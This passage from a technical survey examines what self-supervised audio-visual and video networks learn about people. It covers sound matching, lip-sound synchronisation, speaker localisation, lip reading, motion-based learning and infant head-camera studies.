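Arandjelović and Zisserman inspected the pictures that most activated units at the top of the visual part. In the network trained on Flickr, they found separate units for babies, adults and crowds. The auditory part had units for babies' voices, other human voices and crowds. Arandjelović and Zisserman attribute the person units to the large number of people in user-uploaded videos. The texture control suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because the texture network also trained on home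 videos and developed few object detectors. The evidence for the person units is also less systematic than the counts by Owens and colleagues, since it consists of five pictures per unit under names that the researchers chose themselves.

Other findings hint that the network uses people as evidence of which sounds are likely. A unit for clarinet playing responded mostly to the place where the instrument meets the player's face. Frames of typing fell into two groups, one with hands on the keyboard and one with far fewer hands. Hands are a good sign that someone is typing at that moment, which makes the sound of keys more likely.

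### The random-network check

With 512 units, a few might seem meaningful by chance. Arandjelović and Zisserman tested this on the 34 action classes. For each unit, they took the five pictures that activated it most. They counted a class as covered if at least four of the five pictures for some unit belonged to it. They did the same with an untrained network of the same design, then repeated both counts requiring at least three pictures instead of four.

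| Classes covered, out of 34 | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Visual part, four of five | 10 | 1 |
| Auditory part, four of five | 11 | 1 |
| Visual part, three of five | 23 | 4 |
| Auditory part, three of five | 20 | 3 |

Chance therefore explains only a small part of the result. But this check covered only action classes, such as bowling, singing and playing the violin. It did not include babies, adults or crowds, so it supports the person units only indirectly.

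Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also doesn't show whether the trained one used a shortcut. In *Objects that Sound* (2017), Arandjelović and Zisserman describe a shortcut unrelated to the content of the videos. They had centred the sound of each true pair on a video frame, so its midpoint always fell at a multiple of 0.04 seconds, while the midpoint of the sound in a false pair could fall anywhere. The network apparently learned to detect this difference, probably from traces of audio compression or resampling. Its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 87.6%, but its features became 1–2% worse at finding related pictures and sounds. The earlier network avoided the problem because its training pairs were randomly misaligned by up to a second.

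Extra visual information can also raise accuracy without improving the features. Giving the network 25 frames instead of one increased its accuracy to 84.7% but made it no better at retrieval. Arandjelović and Zisserman suggest that the network may have matched changes in motion to changes in sound, a cue that synchronisation training is designed to use.

### Do these networks listen?

Researchers can also use a trained network to locate the source of a sound in a picture. *Objects that Sound* introduced a version that learns to do this from the matching task alone, and many later models also locate sounds. If such a model uses the sound to find a speaker, the location it predicts should change when the sound changes.

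Models that locate the source of a sound in an image often make poor use of the sound. *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* (Juanola, Haro and Fuentes, 2024) tested models with silence, noise or off-screen sounds, so that nothing in the picture matched the audio. Many models failed to adjust their predictions properly. *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 15 human listeners. In one condition, a bark came from the position of a cat while a silent dog stood elsewhere. The listeners relied mainly on what they heard, but the models relied heavily on the picture, and their accuracy often dropped to chance. Existing models tended to favour objects that were large, central or vocal.

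Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. *Unveiling Visual Biases in Audio-Visual Localization Benchmarks* (2024) reports that models with no sound input beat all the audio-visual models on two benchmarks. One of the models without sound was a detector for hands touching objects, so looking for what someone is holding is evidently a good way to locate the source of a sound.

These failures are consistent with the 2016 detectors. Training on frames and sounds rewards a network for learning which kinds of thing tend to make a noise, including people, whom it can recognise by appearance alone. It is often impossible to tell from one frame whether a particular person is speaking, so the network has little chance to learn to distinguish speakers from silent people.

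### Inside recent audio-visual models

*Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"* (Hamilton, Zisserman and colleagues, 2024) examined a more recent matching network, DenseAV. The network compares every position in a picture with every moment of the sound, keeps the strongest match at each moment and averages these matches over time. It has two sets of features, called heads, and was trained on videos with ordinary sounds and photographs with spoken descriptions. One head came to respond to sounds that objects make, such as a bark, and the other to spoken words, such as "dog".

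The strength of each head's response predicted which dataset a clip came from with an average precision of 99.9%. This measure may exaggerate how well the heads separate sounds from words, because the datasets could also differ in other ways, such as recording quality. A test with new spoken prompts, such as "a picture of a dog", is more convincing. The model located the named object with a mean average precision of 48.7%, compared with 32.2% for the best earlier model.

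DenseAV also shows that speech does not always reward a network for detecting people. In home videos the speaker is often in view, so voices tend to occur with faces, but someone describing a photograph of a dog isn't in the photograph, so their speech rewards the network for finding the dog. It is hard to say how much DenseAV's features come from matching sound to images, because its visual and auditory parts had both already had other self-supervised training.

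*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed look inside current language models that also accept video and sound. The researchers mainly studied Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. They took 500 videos, replaced the soundtrack in half of them with an unrelated one, and asked the model to describe the visuals and sounds in each. Another language model scored the descriptions, giving those of sound 60% on the original videos and 23% on the altered ones.

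In one altered video, a man stands at a microphone while the soundtrack contains accelerating vehicles. The model's description includes the sound of a man speaking. The model in effect predicted the sound from the picture, much as the 2016 network did, and output the prediction as a description of the actual soundtrack.

The correct information was often inside the model. When the researchers used the model's own output layer to convert the activity at the sound positions into words, they got words such as "keyboard" and "horse". These words scored 61.4% for capturing the true sounds. This score is only loosely comparable with the 23%, because a list of decoded words is not a caption. A causal test gave stronger evidence and showed that the picture had been overriding the sound. When the researchers stopped the model's deeper layers from drawing on the video while it wrote, its descriptions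 of the sound in altered videos improved by about half and came close to the level for the originals.

The researchers trace the bias to training. A related model that receives visual input but no audio had 85% of the sound-related words among its top three predictions for the next word. This figure somewhat overstates the role of vision, because the model also received the text written so far, and "the sound of a" narrows the options by itself. The researchers focused on sounds other than speech, so how such models represent voices remains an open question.

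### What replaced these methods

Few researchers now train a network from scratch to predict a summary of sound. Three approaches have taken over.

The matching task now uses much more data and includes text. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's PE-AV on about 100 million pairs of video and sound with machine-written captions. The model learns to match up to ten combinations of video, sound and text, and builds on networks already trained on pictures, sound and text.

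*CAV-MAE Sync* (2025) combines matching with reconstruction. It hides patches of the picture and of the spectrogram and trains the network to fill them in. Part of the loss is the squared error on the hidden patches, so the network can also lower the loss by representing details that make no sound.

Predicting sound from a picture is still used to generate soundtracks. *Sounding that Object* (2025) describes a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into audio. A user can click on the people in a photograph of a street to generate crowd sounds, or on a car to generate engine sounds. The model learns which regions go with which sounds during training, but it also receives text descriptions of the sounds, and its encoders come from models already trained to match text with pictures or audio.

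Researchers have only begun to apply interpretability tools to these systems. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) splits the representations of image–text and audio–text models into large sets of candidate concepts and is, by its own account, the first such analysis for audio and text.

Even if this work finds excellent person detectors, it will be hard to credit them to sound. One of PE-AV's captions describes "a man with fair skin, brown hair, and a red shirt" eating candy. A network trained on millions of captions like this could have learned about people from the words. The networks of 2016 and 2017 were far less capable, but they are better evidence of what a network can learn about people from sound, because they were trained on frames and sounds alone.

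## Predicting whether sound and movement are in time

Unlike a still image, a video captures the movement of lips and hands, which can show who is speaking. In *Audio-Visual Scene Analysis with Self-Supervised Multisensory Features*, Owens and Efros (2018) trained a network to predict whether a video's sound and picture are in time. Korbar, Tran and Torresani (2018) used a similar task in *Cooperative Learning of Audio and Video Models from Self-Supervised Synchronization*.

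### Why presence is not enough

The network receives 4.2 seconds of video and 4.2 seconds of sound from the same recording. In half of the examples the two are aligned. In the others, the researchers shift the sound by 2.0 to 5.8 seconds. Training maximises

L = ½ E[log p(aligned | I, A₀) + log p(shifted | I, Aₜ)]

where I is the images, A₀ the true sound, Aₜ the sound shifted by t seconds, and E the average over videos and shifts. This is log loss with the sign reversed.

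Each video in a training batch appeared twice, once with its true sound and once with its sound shifted in time. People therefore appear equally often with true and shifted sound. Detecting them does not by itself lower the loss, unlike in Arandjelović and Zisserman's matching task, where the false sound comes from another video.

In a hypothetical example, a man in view talks half of the time. At any given moment, his mouth movement matches the presence or absence of a voice in 90% of the aligned examples and 50% of the shifted ones. A network that uses only the mouth or only the voice does no better than guessing, with a loss of 1 bit. A network that compares the two can give "aligned" a probability of 64% when they match and 17% when they don't, which lowers the loss to 0.853 bits. Recognising the mouth also helps, because a curtain that moves as a voice begins is much weaker evidence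 of alignment. Detecting people therefore lowers the loss only when the network uses it to compare movement with sound.

Compression can give models a shortcut on this task too. Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Sparse in Space and Time* that the traces compression leaves in some file formats reveal when a clip starts.

### What the network responded to

Owens and Efros trained a network on about 750,000 videos from AudioSet without using the labels. On new videos it was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the sounds came from off screen. People also found the task hard. Thirty paid online workers compared an aligned and a shifted version of the same video and picked out the shifted one 66.6% of the time, even though they had 15 seconds of video and the shift was always 5 seconds.

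The network did best on videos of speech, such as news anchoring, answering questions and testifying. In *Synchformer*, Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2024) later trained networks to choose among 21 possible offsets between sound and picture, so guessing would be right about 5% of the time. On recorded talks, with the whole scene in view, the network chose the exact offset 86.5% of the time. On videos with brief, occasional sounds, the best version did so 46.8% of the time. A speaker's lips and voice can be compared almost every second, whereas a brief sound such as a lion's roar may occur only once in a clip.

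Owens and Efros scored each position in a video separately to find out which parts most affected the network's answers, as the earlier work on still images had done. A large positive or negative score means the position pushed the network strongly toward one answer. The strongest responses were mostly to faces and moving mouths, and the videos with the weakest responses contained relatively few faces. In a set of action videos with distinctive sounds, faces drew strong responses in almost every category, so the researchers had to remove the frames with faces to show what else the network responded to.

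This evidence for faces is qualitative, because Owens and Efros showed the top-ranked examples but did not count how often the strongest response fell on a face. Among things other than faces, strobe lights with music drew some of the strongest responses, so the network evidently responds to things that change in time with sound, whether or not they are people.

To measure how much the timing task adds to random pairing, the researchers also trained the same network to tell a video's own sound from sound taken from another video. They then fine-tuned both versions to recognise human actions. The version trained on timing reached 82.1%, the one trained on random pairs 78.7%, and the network without any earlier training 68.1%. Random pairing therefore gave most of the benefit, and timing added 3.4 points.

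Another experiment gives better evidence that the features capture lip movement. Owens and Efros extended the network to separate the voice of a visible speaker from a second voice mixed into the soundtrack. When they replaced the video with a single repeated frame, the error rose from 10.7 to 13.2 for a man and a woman, and from 11.9 to 16.2 for two speakers of the same gender. A still face is often enough to tell whether the visible speaker has the higher or lower voice, but when both speakers are the same gender, the network needs to use the lips. The network had no built-in face detector, but the clips came from VoxCeleb, a collection of interviews and other speech whose makers had used a face detector to find the speakers.

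### Finding the speaker

*Self-Supervised Learning of Audio-Visual Objects from Video* (Afouras, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that locates and tracks speakers. Like DenseAV, it compares each position in a frame with the sound at that moment, producing a map S(x, y, t) of how well they match. Training uses only the best match in each frame, max S(x, y, t), and teaches the network to make this score higher for the true sound than for time-shifted sound from the same clip. Because one well-matched position is enough, the map can concentrate on a mouth. The system then averages the map along the paths of moving points and takes the peaks as possible speakers.

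Afouras and colleagues tested several methods on recorded talks. They counted a predicted point as correct if it lay inside the box around the speaker's face.

| Method | Speaker located |
|---|---|
| Random point | 2.9% |
| Centre of the frame | 25.9% |
| Network of Owens and Efros | 24.8% |
| Single-frame matching network from *Objects that Sound* | 58.1% |
| Network of Afouras and colleagues | 99.7% |

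The network with the striking pictures of faces did slightly worse at locating speakers than always choosing the centre. Afouras and colleagues attribute this to its imprecise timing, since it combines evidence over a long stretch of video and so makes large errors when the speaker moves. Its strongest responses may still fall on faces, but the pictures did not show how poorly it locates a speaker in an ordinary clip.

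The new network learned to find faces without a face detector or labelled boxes. But its training clips came from a collection made for lip reading, so they showed talking heads. Training also used sounds from other clips at first and time-shifted sounds later. The early stage rewards recognising what kinds of things speak, so the result doesn't show that timing alone would have been enough.

Unlike the still-image networks, this one can tell a speaker from a silent person. It detected who was speaking in a filmed panel discussion with an average F1 score of 90.8%, compared with 89.5% for an earlier synchronisation system that relied on a face detector. The F1 score accounts for both missed detections and false alarms.

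Afouras and colleagues also adapted the network to cartoons and puppets. In *The Simpsons* it located 98.8% of speakers, compared with 72.1% for the better of two standard face detectors and 62.0% for always choosing the centre of the frame. In *Sesame Street* it located 81.0%, but choosing the centre gave 80.1%, so the puppet result shows little. A puppet's mouth follows speech only loosely, and for both programmes the researchers trained the network with sounds from other clips instead of shifted ones. The cartoon result therefore shows that a network can learn to find speakers that don't look human by matching pictures with sounds, but it is little evidence about timing.

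### Matching voices with faces

Voices also carry information about who is speaking. *Learnable PINs* (Nagrani, Albanie and Zisserman, 2018) trained a network to give similar representations to a face and a voice from the same person. The training needed no names, because a face and a voice from one continuous shot of a speaker almost certainly belong together. It used a face and three seconds of voice from different moments of the shot, so that matching them would depend on lasting traits rather than lip movements or passing emotions.

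With D as the distance between the encodings of a face and a voice, the loss for a pair is

- D² if they come from the same shot;
- max(0, 0.6 − D)² if they come from different shots.

The second line pushes mismatched pairs apart to a distance of 0.6. If two shots happen to show the same person, training pushes apart a face and a voice that belong together. *Unsupervised Voice-Face Representation Learning by Cross-Modal Prototype Contrast* (2022) reduces this problem by comparing each example with group averages instead of individual examples.

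A separate, existing system found the faces, tracked them and checked that their mouths moved in time with the sound. The network received only the cropped face.

Nagrani and colleagues tested the network on people it had never encountered, measuring how often it rated a true pair as closer than a false one. Guessing would give 50%. The network scored 63.5% when trained from random weights and 78.5% when it started from networks trained on labelled faces and voices. The pretrained version's score fell to 61.1% when the false pairs had the same gender as the true ones, and to 58.8% when they also had the same nationality and age. More than two thirds of its advantage over guessing therefore came from these three traits. The rest may reflect subtler links between face and voice, but it is weak evidence that the network represents individual people.

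Recent systems still use these traits. *Linking Faces and Voices Across Languages* (Moscati, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the FAME 2026 challenge, in which systems judged whether a face and a voice belonged to the same person when the language spoken was absent from the training data. The winner's equal error rate, at which it accepts false pairs as often as it rejects true ones, was 23.99%, compared with 41.57% for the organisers' baseline and 50% for guessing. *Shared Multi-modal Embedding Space for Face-Voice Association* (Simic, Riedhammer and Bocklet, 2025) describes the winning system, which includes a component for extracting age and gender.

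### Reading lips

Predicting missing speech requires identifying which words the lips form, unlike judging whether lips and voice are in time. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced AV-HuBERT, which learns in five rounds.

1. A face detector finds the mouth in every frame, and the system crops the picture to it.
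2. A clustering method sorts short slices of the sound into 100 groups, which serve as the first prediction targets.
3. The researchers hide parts of the sound and swap parts of the video for other stretches of the same video. In half of the examples they remove the sound or the picture entirely.
4. The network predicts the cluster of the sound at each affected moment.
5. The researchers sort the network's own activity into clusters and use these as the targets for the next round.

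If zₜ is the correct cluster at moment t, and M is the set of moments at which some sound or picture is hidden, the loss is

L = −Σ log pₜ(zₜ), summed over t in M

After one round, the clusters matched speech sounds better. The share of moments that belonged to the most common speech sound in their cluster rose from 30.3% to 47.3%, with 100 clusters both before and after.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to transcribe speech from silent video. With 30 hours of transcribed video for fine-tuning, the large version had a word error rate of 32.5% after self-supervised training and 92.3% without it. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

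Comparing two targets shows how much of the learning depends on sound. Two smaller networks received only silent video, but one predicted clusters of sound and the other predicted clusters based on edges and brightness in the picture. After further rounds and fine-tuning, the first had an error rate of 69.1% and the second 80.1%. As in the texture control for still images, the network learned much less about what people were doing when its target was computed from the picture.

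Lip reading also requires context. "P" and "b" look the same on the lips, so the network has to use the surrounding speech to tell "pack" from "back". Networks of this kind also retain information about who is speaking, though the target seems to reward this less directly. *Learning Lip-Based Audio-Visual Speaker Embeddings with AV-HuBERT* (2022) cites several analyses that found rich speaker information, especially in the earlier layers.

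Lip-reading models have since become much more accurate. *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents FLARE, which had an error rate of 13.2% on a test set where AV-HuBERT's best version had 26.9%. Some of the gain came from a large language model that helps turn the lip features into text. Without that model, FLARE's error rate was 15.9%. FLARE also trained on nearly three times as much video as AV-HuBERT. On a separate collection of more varied videos, FLARE's error rate was 34.3%.

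FLARE's prediction targets come from Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on transcribed recordings, so human-written text indirectly shapes FLARE's training. In an early version, replacing these targets with ones computed directly from the sound raised the error rate from 43.3% to 47.8%. FLARE's input includes the whole face as well as the lips, which makes it more reliable when the speaker's head is turned. These networks are good evidence that predicting speech teaches a model to read mouths. But because faces are detected when the data is prepared, as with AV-HuBERT, the results can't show that predicting speech would teach a model to find people.

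### From speech to intention

The synchronisation target does little to make a network represent what a speaker intends. A person's lips move in time with their voice whether they say "I'd love to" sincerely or sarcastically, so once the network has compared the movement with the sound, information about sincerity adds almost nothing to the prediction. Voice-to-face matching discourages representing intentions more directly, because it rewards features of a speaker that stay the same, and intentions change from moment to moment.

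Predicting hidden speech comes closer to making a model represent people. Knowing that a woman wants to leave a party makes it easier to guess the missing word in "I should get my…". But the model may predict "coat" from the surrounding words without representing what she wants. Zhang and colleagues tested FLARE on lip reading and left open whether it captures non-linguistic cues.

Facial expressions may also indicate a speaker's state of mind. Koepke (2019), in *Self-supervised and Cross-modal Learning from Videos*, trained a network to turn one frame of a talking face into another frame from the same shot, without using sound. The encodings it learned could be used to estimate head pose and facial expression. Each training video was already a track of a single face, so here too the network did not have to find the face. An expression is also only a clue to what someone feels or wants, since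 people smile out of politeness as well as pleasure.

The most recent uses of synchronisation concern how people speak. *When Speech Meets Lips* (2026), for example, applies it to assessing language learners' pronunciation. None of the experiments from Owens and Efros to Zhang and colleagues tests for intentions. One could test for them by filming people saying "It's cold in here", sometimes to get a window closed and sometimes as a passing remark. The words would be identical, so lip-reading could not distinguish the two cases. A linear probe on the network's activity would have to tell them apart better than a classifier given only the pitch, loudness and timing of the voice.

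## Learning from motion: tracking, camera movement and hands

Silent video also provides prediction targets, because both the camera and the things it films move. A network can learn to estimate how the camera moved, to match a patch with the same patch some frames later, or to predict from a single frame which pixels move together. Only the last of these does much to make a network represent people differently from buildings.

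### Estimating the camera's movement

In *Learning to See by Moving*, Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015) trained a network to estimate how a camera had moved between two frames. One set of frames came from a car driving through city streets, and the car's sensors supplied the correct answers. Two copies of the network each processed one frame. Further layers then combined their outputs and chose one of 20 ranges for each of sideways movement, forward movement and turning.

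To do this, the network has to find the same points in both frames and compare their positions. If the camera moves sideways by t metres without turning, a fixed point at distance D shifts in the image by

shift = f t / D

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 700 and the camera moves 0.2 metres. A building 20 metres away shifts by 7 pixels, and a lamp post 5 metres away by 28. A pedestrian 5 metres away who walks 0.2 metres in the same direction doesn't shift at all, so using her as a reference point would suggest that the camera had stood still. The network can avoid this error by relying on the buildings and discarding points that disagree with them. It doesn't need to recognise that one of those points belongs to a person.

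The features learned by Agrawal and colleagues' network fit this account. Most units in the first layer detected colours, which help to match points between frames. A classifier that used the top convolutional layer, trained on 20 labelled examples for each of 397 kinds of scene, was right 12.4% of the time. A network trained on human labels for about the same number of images scored 12.5%. Networks can therefore learn something about scenes from this target, but the street footage showed "few pedestrians", so the experiment provides little evidence about how they represent people.

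### Matching a tracked patch

Wang and Gupta (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos*, used 100,000 YouTube videos. They looked for points that moved after a correction for camera movement, placed a box around the area with the most such points, and followed it for 30 frames with a tracking program. The first and last patches, X and X⁺, probably show the same thing. A third patch, X⁻, comes from another video. With D as the distance between two encodings, the loss is

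L = max(0, D(X, X⁺) − D(X, X⁻) + 0.5)

Suppose X and X⁺ show the same woman in a red coat and their distance is 0.2. If X⁻ is a potted plant at a distance of 0.9 from X, the loss is zero. If X⁻ is another woman in a red coat at a distance of 0.4, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the two women apart. Later in training, Wang and Gupta chose the patches with the highest loss. The target rewards a network for telling individual things apart, which it may be able to do from details such as the colour of a coat.

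The loss still allows similar objects to have similar encodings, as long as encodings of the same object are closer together. Wang and Gupta tested this by finding the nearest neighbours of objects in a standard collection of photographs. The neighbours belonged to the same category as the object 40% of the time, compared with 19% for a network with random weights and 62% for one trained on human labels. Of the five units they chose to display, one responded to animal heads and another to potted plants. They used movement to select the training patches, but didn't train the network to predict what would move.

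### Predicting which pixels move together

*Learning Features by Watching Objects Move* (Pathak, Girshick and colleagues, 2016) derived its prediction target from movement. Without using human labels, a program searched 205,000 videos for regions that moved differently from the background and marked them with masks. The network received a single frame, cropped around the moving region, and predicted whether each pixel belonged to the mask.

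With only one frame, the network has to rely on what kinds of thing tend to move. A woman may have much the same outline as the statue beside her, but only she is likely to walk away. Grouping by colour doesn't work well either, because her coat, face and shoes look different but move together. Recognising people, animals and vehicles therefore reduces the loss, while recognising buildings helps mainly by ruling them out as things that move.

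The training masks were poor, with an average intersection over union of 13.1% against human outlines, but the trained network's own masks scored 24.8%. Pathak and colleagues explain that a network with limited capacity can't memorise unsystematic errors and may learn the pattern underneath them. The crop does make the task easier, because it contains something that moves. They shifted and resized the crops at random so that predicting a blob in the centre would not work, but sharp focus or strong contrast could still reveal the object.

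Pathak and colleagues also compared the three targets by freezing the convolutional layers and training the rest to detect 20 kinds of object. Mean average precision was 17.1% for camera movement, 35.7% for tracked patches and 40.3% for motion masks. This order is what one would expect from the targets, but the camera-movement network was trained on only about 20,000 different frames, and the motion-mask network on 1.6 million. The motion-mask network also did well at recognising human actions, which they think may be because its training videos contained many people.

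In *Unsupervised Multi-object Segmentation by Predicting Probable Motion Patterns*, Karazija, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict a range of possible motions for each region, including no motion, because things that usually move are sometimes still. A parked car can then count as an object.

*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the idea to 421 million frames, mostly from driving videos. Its method also finds parked cars, but for a different reason. When the camera moves, a near object shifts more than the background, as the lamp post did against the building. The resulting masks separate objects whether or not they can move by themselves. Li and colleagues tested the network on estimating depth, detecting objects in three dimensions and driving, tasks in which separating objects matters more than telling people from things.

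Even when the camera is still, movement only loosely indicates an agent, because cars, balls and branches move too. Identifying hands requires a more specific kind of movement.

### Mover events

Hands are small and constantly change shape, yet infants learn to recognise them early. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, proposed that infants could find hands by their effects. A *mover* event is one in which a moving region of the image reaches a still region and makes it move or change. Ullman and colleagues divided each frame into cells of 30 × 30 pixels. Their algorithm reports an event in a cell if

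1. the cell is stable for at least two seconds;
2. motion then enters the cell and leaves it within one second;
3. the cell is stable again for at least two seconds;
4. the cell looks different from before.

When a hand takes a cup from a table, the cell where the cup stood meets all four conditions. When someone walks past the table, the cell fails the fourth, because the cup is still there. The algorithm needs only local motion and a comparison of before and after, and has no description of a hand or even of an object.

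The training and test videos totaled about 65 minutes. A fixed camera filmed people handling objects, moving their hands freely and walking about, as well as objects such as rolling balls. The algorithm cut out a 90 × 90 pixel patch around each mover event and tracked it for two seconds. It collected 2,500 patches, about 65% of which showed hands, and used another 2,500 patches from nearby as negative examples.

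A standard classifier trained on these patches had 97% precision but only 2% recall, so its detections were nearly always correct but it missed almost all the hands in the videos. It found mainly hands that were grasping something, like those in its training examples.

The algorithm then used its most confident detections to find more hands. It tracked detected hands for two seconds to collect pictures of the same hands in other shapes. A second classifier learned where hands lie relative to the rest of the body by following features from the face through the shoulder and arm. If a man raises his arm in a familiar way but makes a fist for the first time, the second classifier can locate the fist and add it to the training examples. The first classifier can recognise a familiar hand when the arm is in an unfamiliar position. After three rounds, the system performed nearly as well as one trained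 on manually labelled hands from the same videos.

### Comparison with other cues

Ullman and colleagues checked whether more general cues would have picked out hands as well. For each cue, they counted how many of 2,500 candidate regions contained a hand.

| Cue | Regions with a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
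| Visual salience (standing out from the surroundings) | 0.5% |
| Likelihood of containing some object | 0.2% |

Mover events also made better training examples than general motion. At a recall of 2%, the detector trained on mover events was right 91% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained on general motion. The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of videos. Half of the general-motion regions came from footage of people walking without touching anything, where much of the movement is legs and bodies. That footage produced no mover events, so it couldn't add bad examples to the mover set.

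Infants also see their own hands, which could teach them what hands look like. To test this, Ullman and colleagues filmed two adults' hands with a camera near the head and trained a detector on the footage. On other people's freely moving hands, it had a precision of about 15% at a recall of 2%, compared with 97% for the mover detector. On hands handling objects, its precision never reached 5%. People see their own hands from an unusual angle, and the hands in this footage were moving around instead of picking things up.

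### From hands to gaze

People often look at an object just before they touch it, so a mover event indicates where someone was probably looking. Ullman and colleagues used this to teach their system to detect the direction of gaze.

At the start of each event, a face detector found the person's face. The system stored the picture of the face with the direction from the face's centre to the cell where the contact occurred. To estimate gaze in a new picture, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. Much of the information may come from the turn of the head, since the system receives the whole face and not just the eyes.

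Eight people each moved objects around on a table roughly 50 times, with no instructions about where to look. The system trained on seven of them and estimated the gaze of the eighth. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same face pictures. The test may have been somewhat easier than everyday gaze reading, because the researchers left out pictures in which the face detector failed or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees. They also treated the direction of the object the person touched as the correct answer, so someone who reached for a cup while watching the door would have counted as looking at the cup.

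Ullman and colleagues gave the system an existing face detector, and they cite evidence that infants can detect faces before they can follow gaze. The classifier that locates hands from the rest of the body also starts from the face. The experiment therefore shows how a system that can already find faces might learn about gaze. Its output is only a direction in the image. If Maria looks at the drawer, the system can estimate the angle of her gaze, but it does not represent her desire for the keys or her belief that they are inside.

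### Is a built-in bias necessary?

Ullman and colleagues claim that the abilities their system acquired "do not emerge without domain-specific biases". The bias they propose is a sensitivity to mover events, not an innate concept of a hand, and they leave open whether infants learn this sensitivity from something simpler.

Their results are good evidence that such a bias would help, but weaker evidence that nothing else would work. In the comparisons with rival cues, several general methods available in 2012 did not single out hands. None of these methods trained a deep network on hundreds of hours of video. Such a network might develop useful features without any cue for hands.

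Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, came closer to testing this. They used SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras that three children wore for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. They cut one child's recordings into episodes of about five minutes and trained a network to predict which episode a frame came from. These episode labels did not identify hands, contact or agents. They then trained linear probes on labelled frames.

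One probe had to tell hands from feet, which often appear together. It did about as well as one using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the examples shown, the correct parts of the image drove the answer. A general-purpose network can therefore learn features that separate hands from feet without a mover cue.

This counts against a strong reading of the 2012 claim, but the two tasks differ. The probe needed human labels to learn which frames showed hands, whereas the mover system found its own examples. Choosing between "hand" and "foot" is also easier than locating a hand in a cluttered room, and it doesn't require distinguishing a hand grasping a cup from one resting beside it. The label "hand" covers both the child's own hands and a parent's, although the own-hands experiment suggests that the difference matters. Individual units were generally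 not very selective for any one category, so the information was probably spread across many of them.

The background may also have helped. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained newer networks on the same recordings and tested them on nine tasks, mostly recognising or outlining objects and places. Networks trained on one child's video reached about 70% of the performance of a similar network trained on ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. But the child-trained networks relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did, so they might recognise a foot partly by the floor under it.

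### Faces, gaze and actions

These experiments show much less about faces. Orhan, Gupta and Lake removed "mom" and "book" from their labelled frames to balance the test, because both had far more examples than any other category. This was reasonable for comparing categories, but it excluded the child's mother, one of the things the child looked at most.

Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for single units that matched named concepts. Their main network had learned from one child's video paired with transcripts of the parents' speech. They tested it on pictures of single objects against a white background, which can't show whether a unit responds to a hand in use or to someone's gaze. They found matching units for slightly less than half of the 200 object categories. They also found matches for about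 28% of the categories in a version with random weights, so many of the matches may have little to do with training.

In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid 90% of each short video clip and trained a network to fill in the missing pixels. They then fine-tuned it to recognise 174 actions, such as pouring something until it overflows, using 10 or 50 labelled examples of each. The network did much better than one without this pretraining, and about as well as one pretrained on a similar amount of YouTube video.

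A control network that processed one frame at a time did substantially worse on these actions, so movement mattered. The gap was smaller on a second set of actions, taken from YouTube, probably because objects and scenes often indicate the action, as when a bathtub suggests washing.

Before fine-tuning on labelled examples, the network's encodings of ten simple actions, which most children can name by 30 months, showed little grouping by action. After fine-tuning with 50 examples per action, its top five guesses included the correct answer 56% of the time for these ten actions and 64% for the rest. The child's video evidently made actions easier to learn from labels, but recognising that someone is pouring doesn't require representing why they are doing it.

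None of these tests measured whether a network could follow another person's gaze. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) used camera wearers' own gaze to help a network learn about objects. They cropped adults' head-camera video around the point where the wearer was probably looking, which raised accuracy at recognising particular objects against changing backgrounds from 25.9% to 30.4%.

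### Adding a bias to general training

A general bias towards objects may be useful even if it isn't necessary. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that learns words from a child's video by matching them with candidate objects it tracks over time, instead of only with the whole frame. Its average accuracy on 15 categories was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the network Ke and colleagues studied. The gains were concentrated in things that are often small or partly hidden, including hands and feet. Such a bias can therefore help a model recognise hands, although this system also learned from words.

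SAYCam records only a small part of what a child sees, so more footage could reduce the need for any bias. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) draws on the same collection. Both train networks to predict parts of the video rather than a target designed to find hands.

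A fairer test of the 2012 claim would train two networks on the same infant video, one with mover events as an extra signal, and compare how many labels each needs to find hands and estimate gaze. The original algorithm would not work on this video because it requires a cell to stay stable for two seconds before and after each contact, and a child's head rarely stays still that long. The system would first have to estimate the camera's movement and correct for it.

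## Predicting future frames of video

Pathak and colleagues used motion masks to train a network to mark things that tend to move. A network that predicts future frames must also work out where those things go and what they look like when they get there. In home videos, the moving things are often people.

### Generating the future from one image

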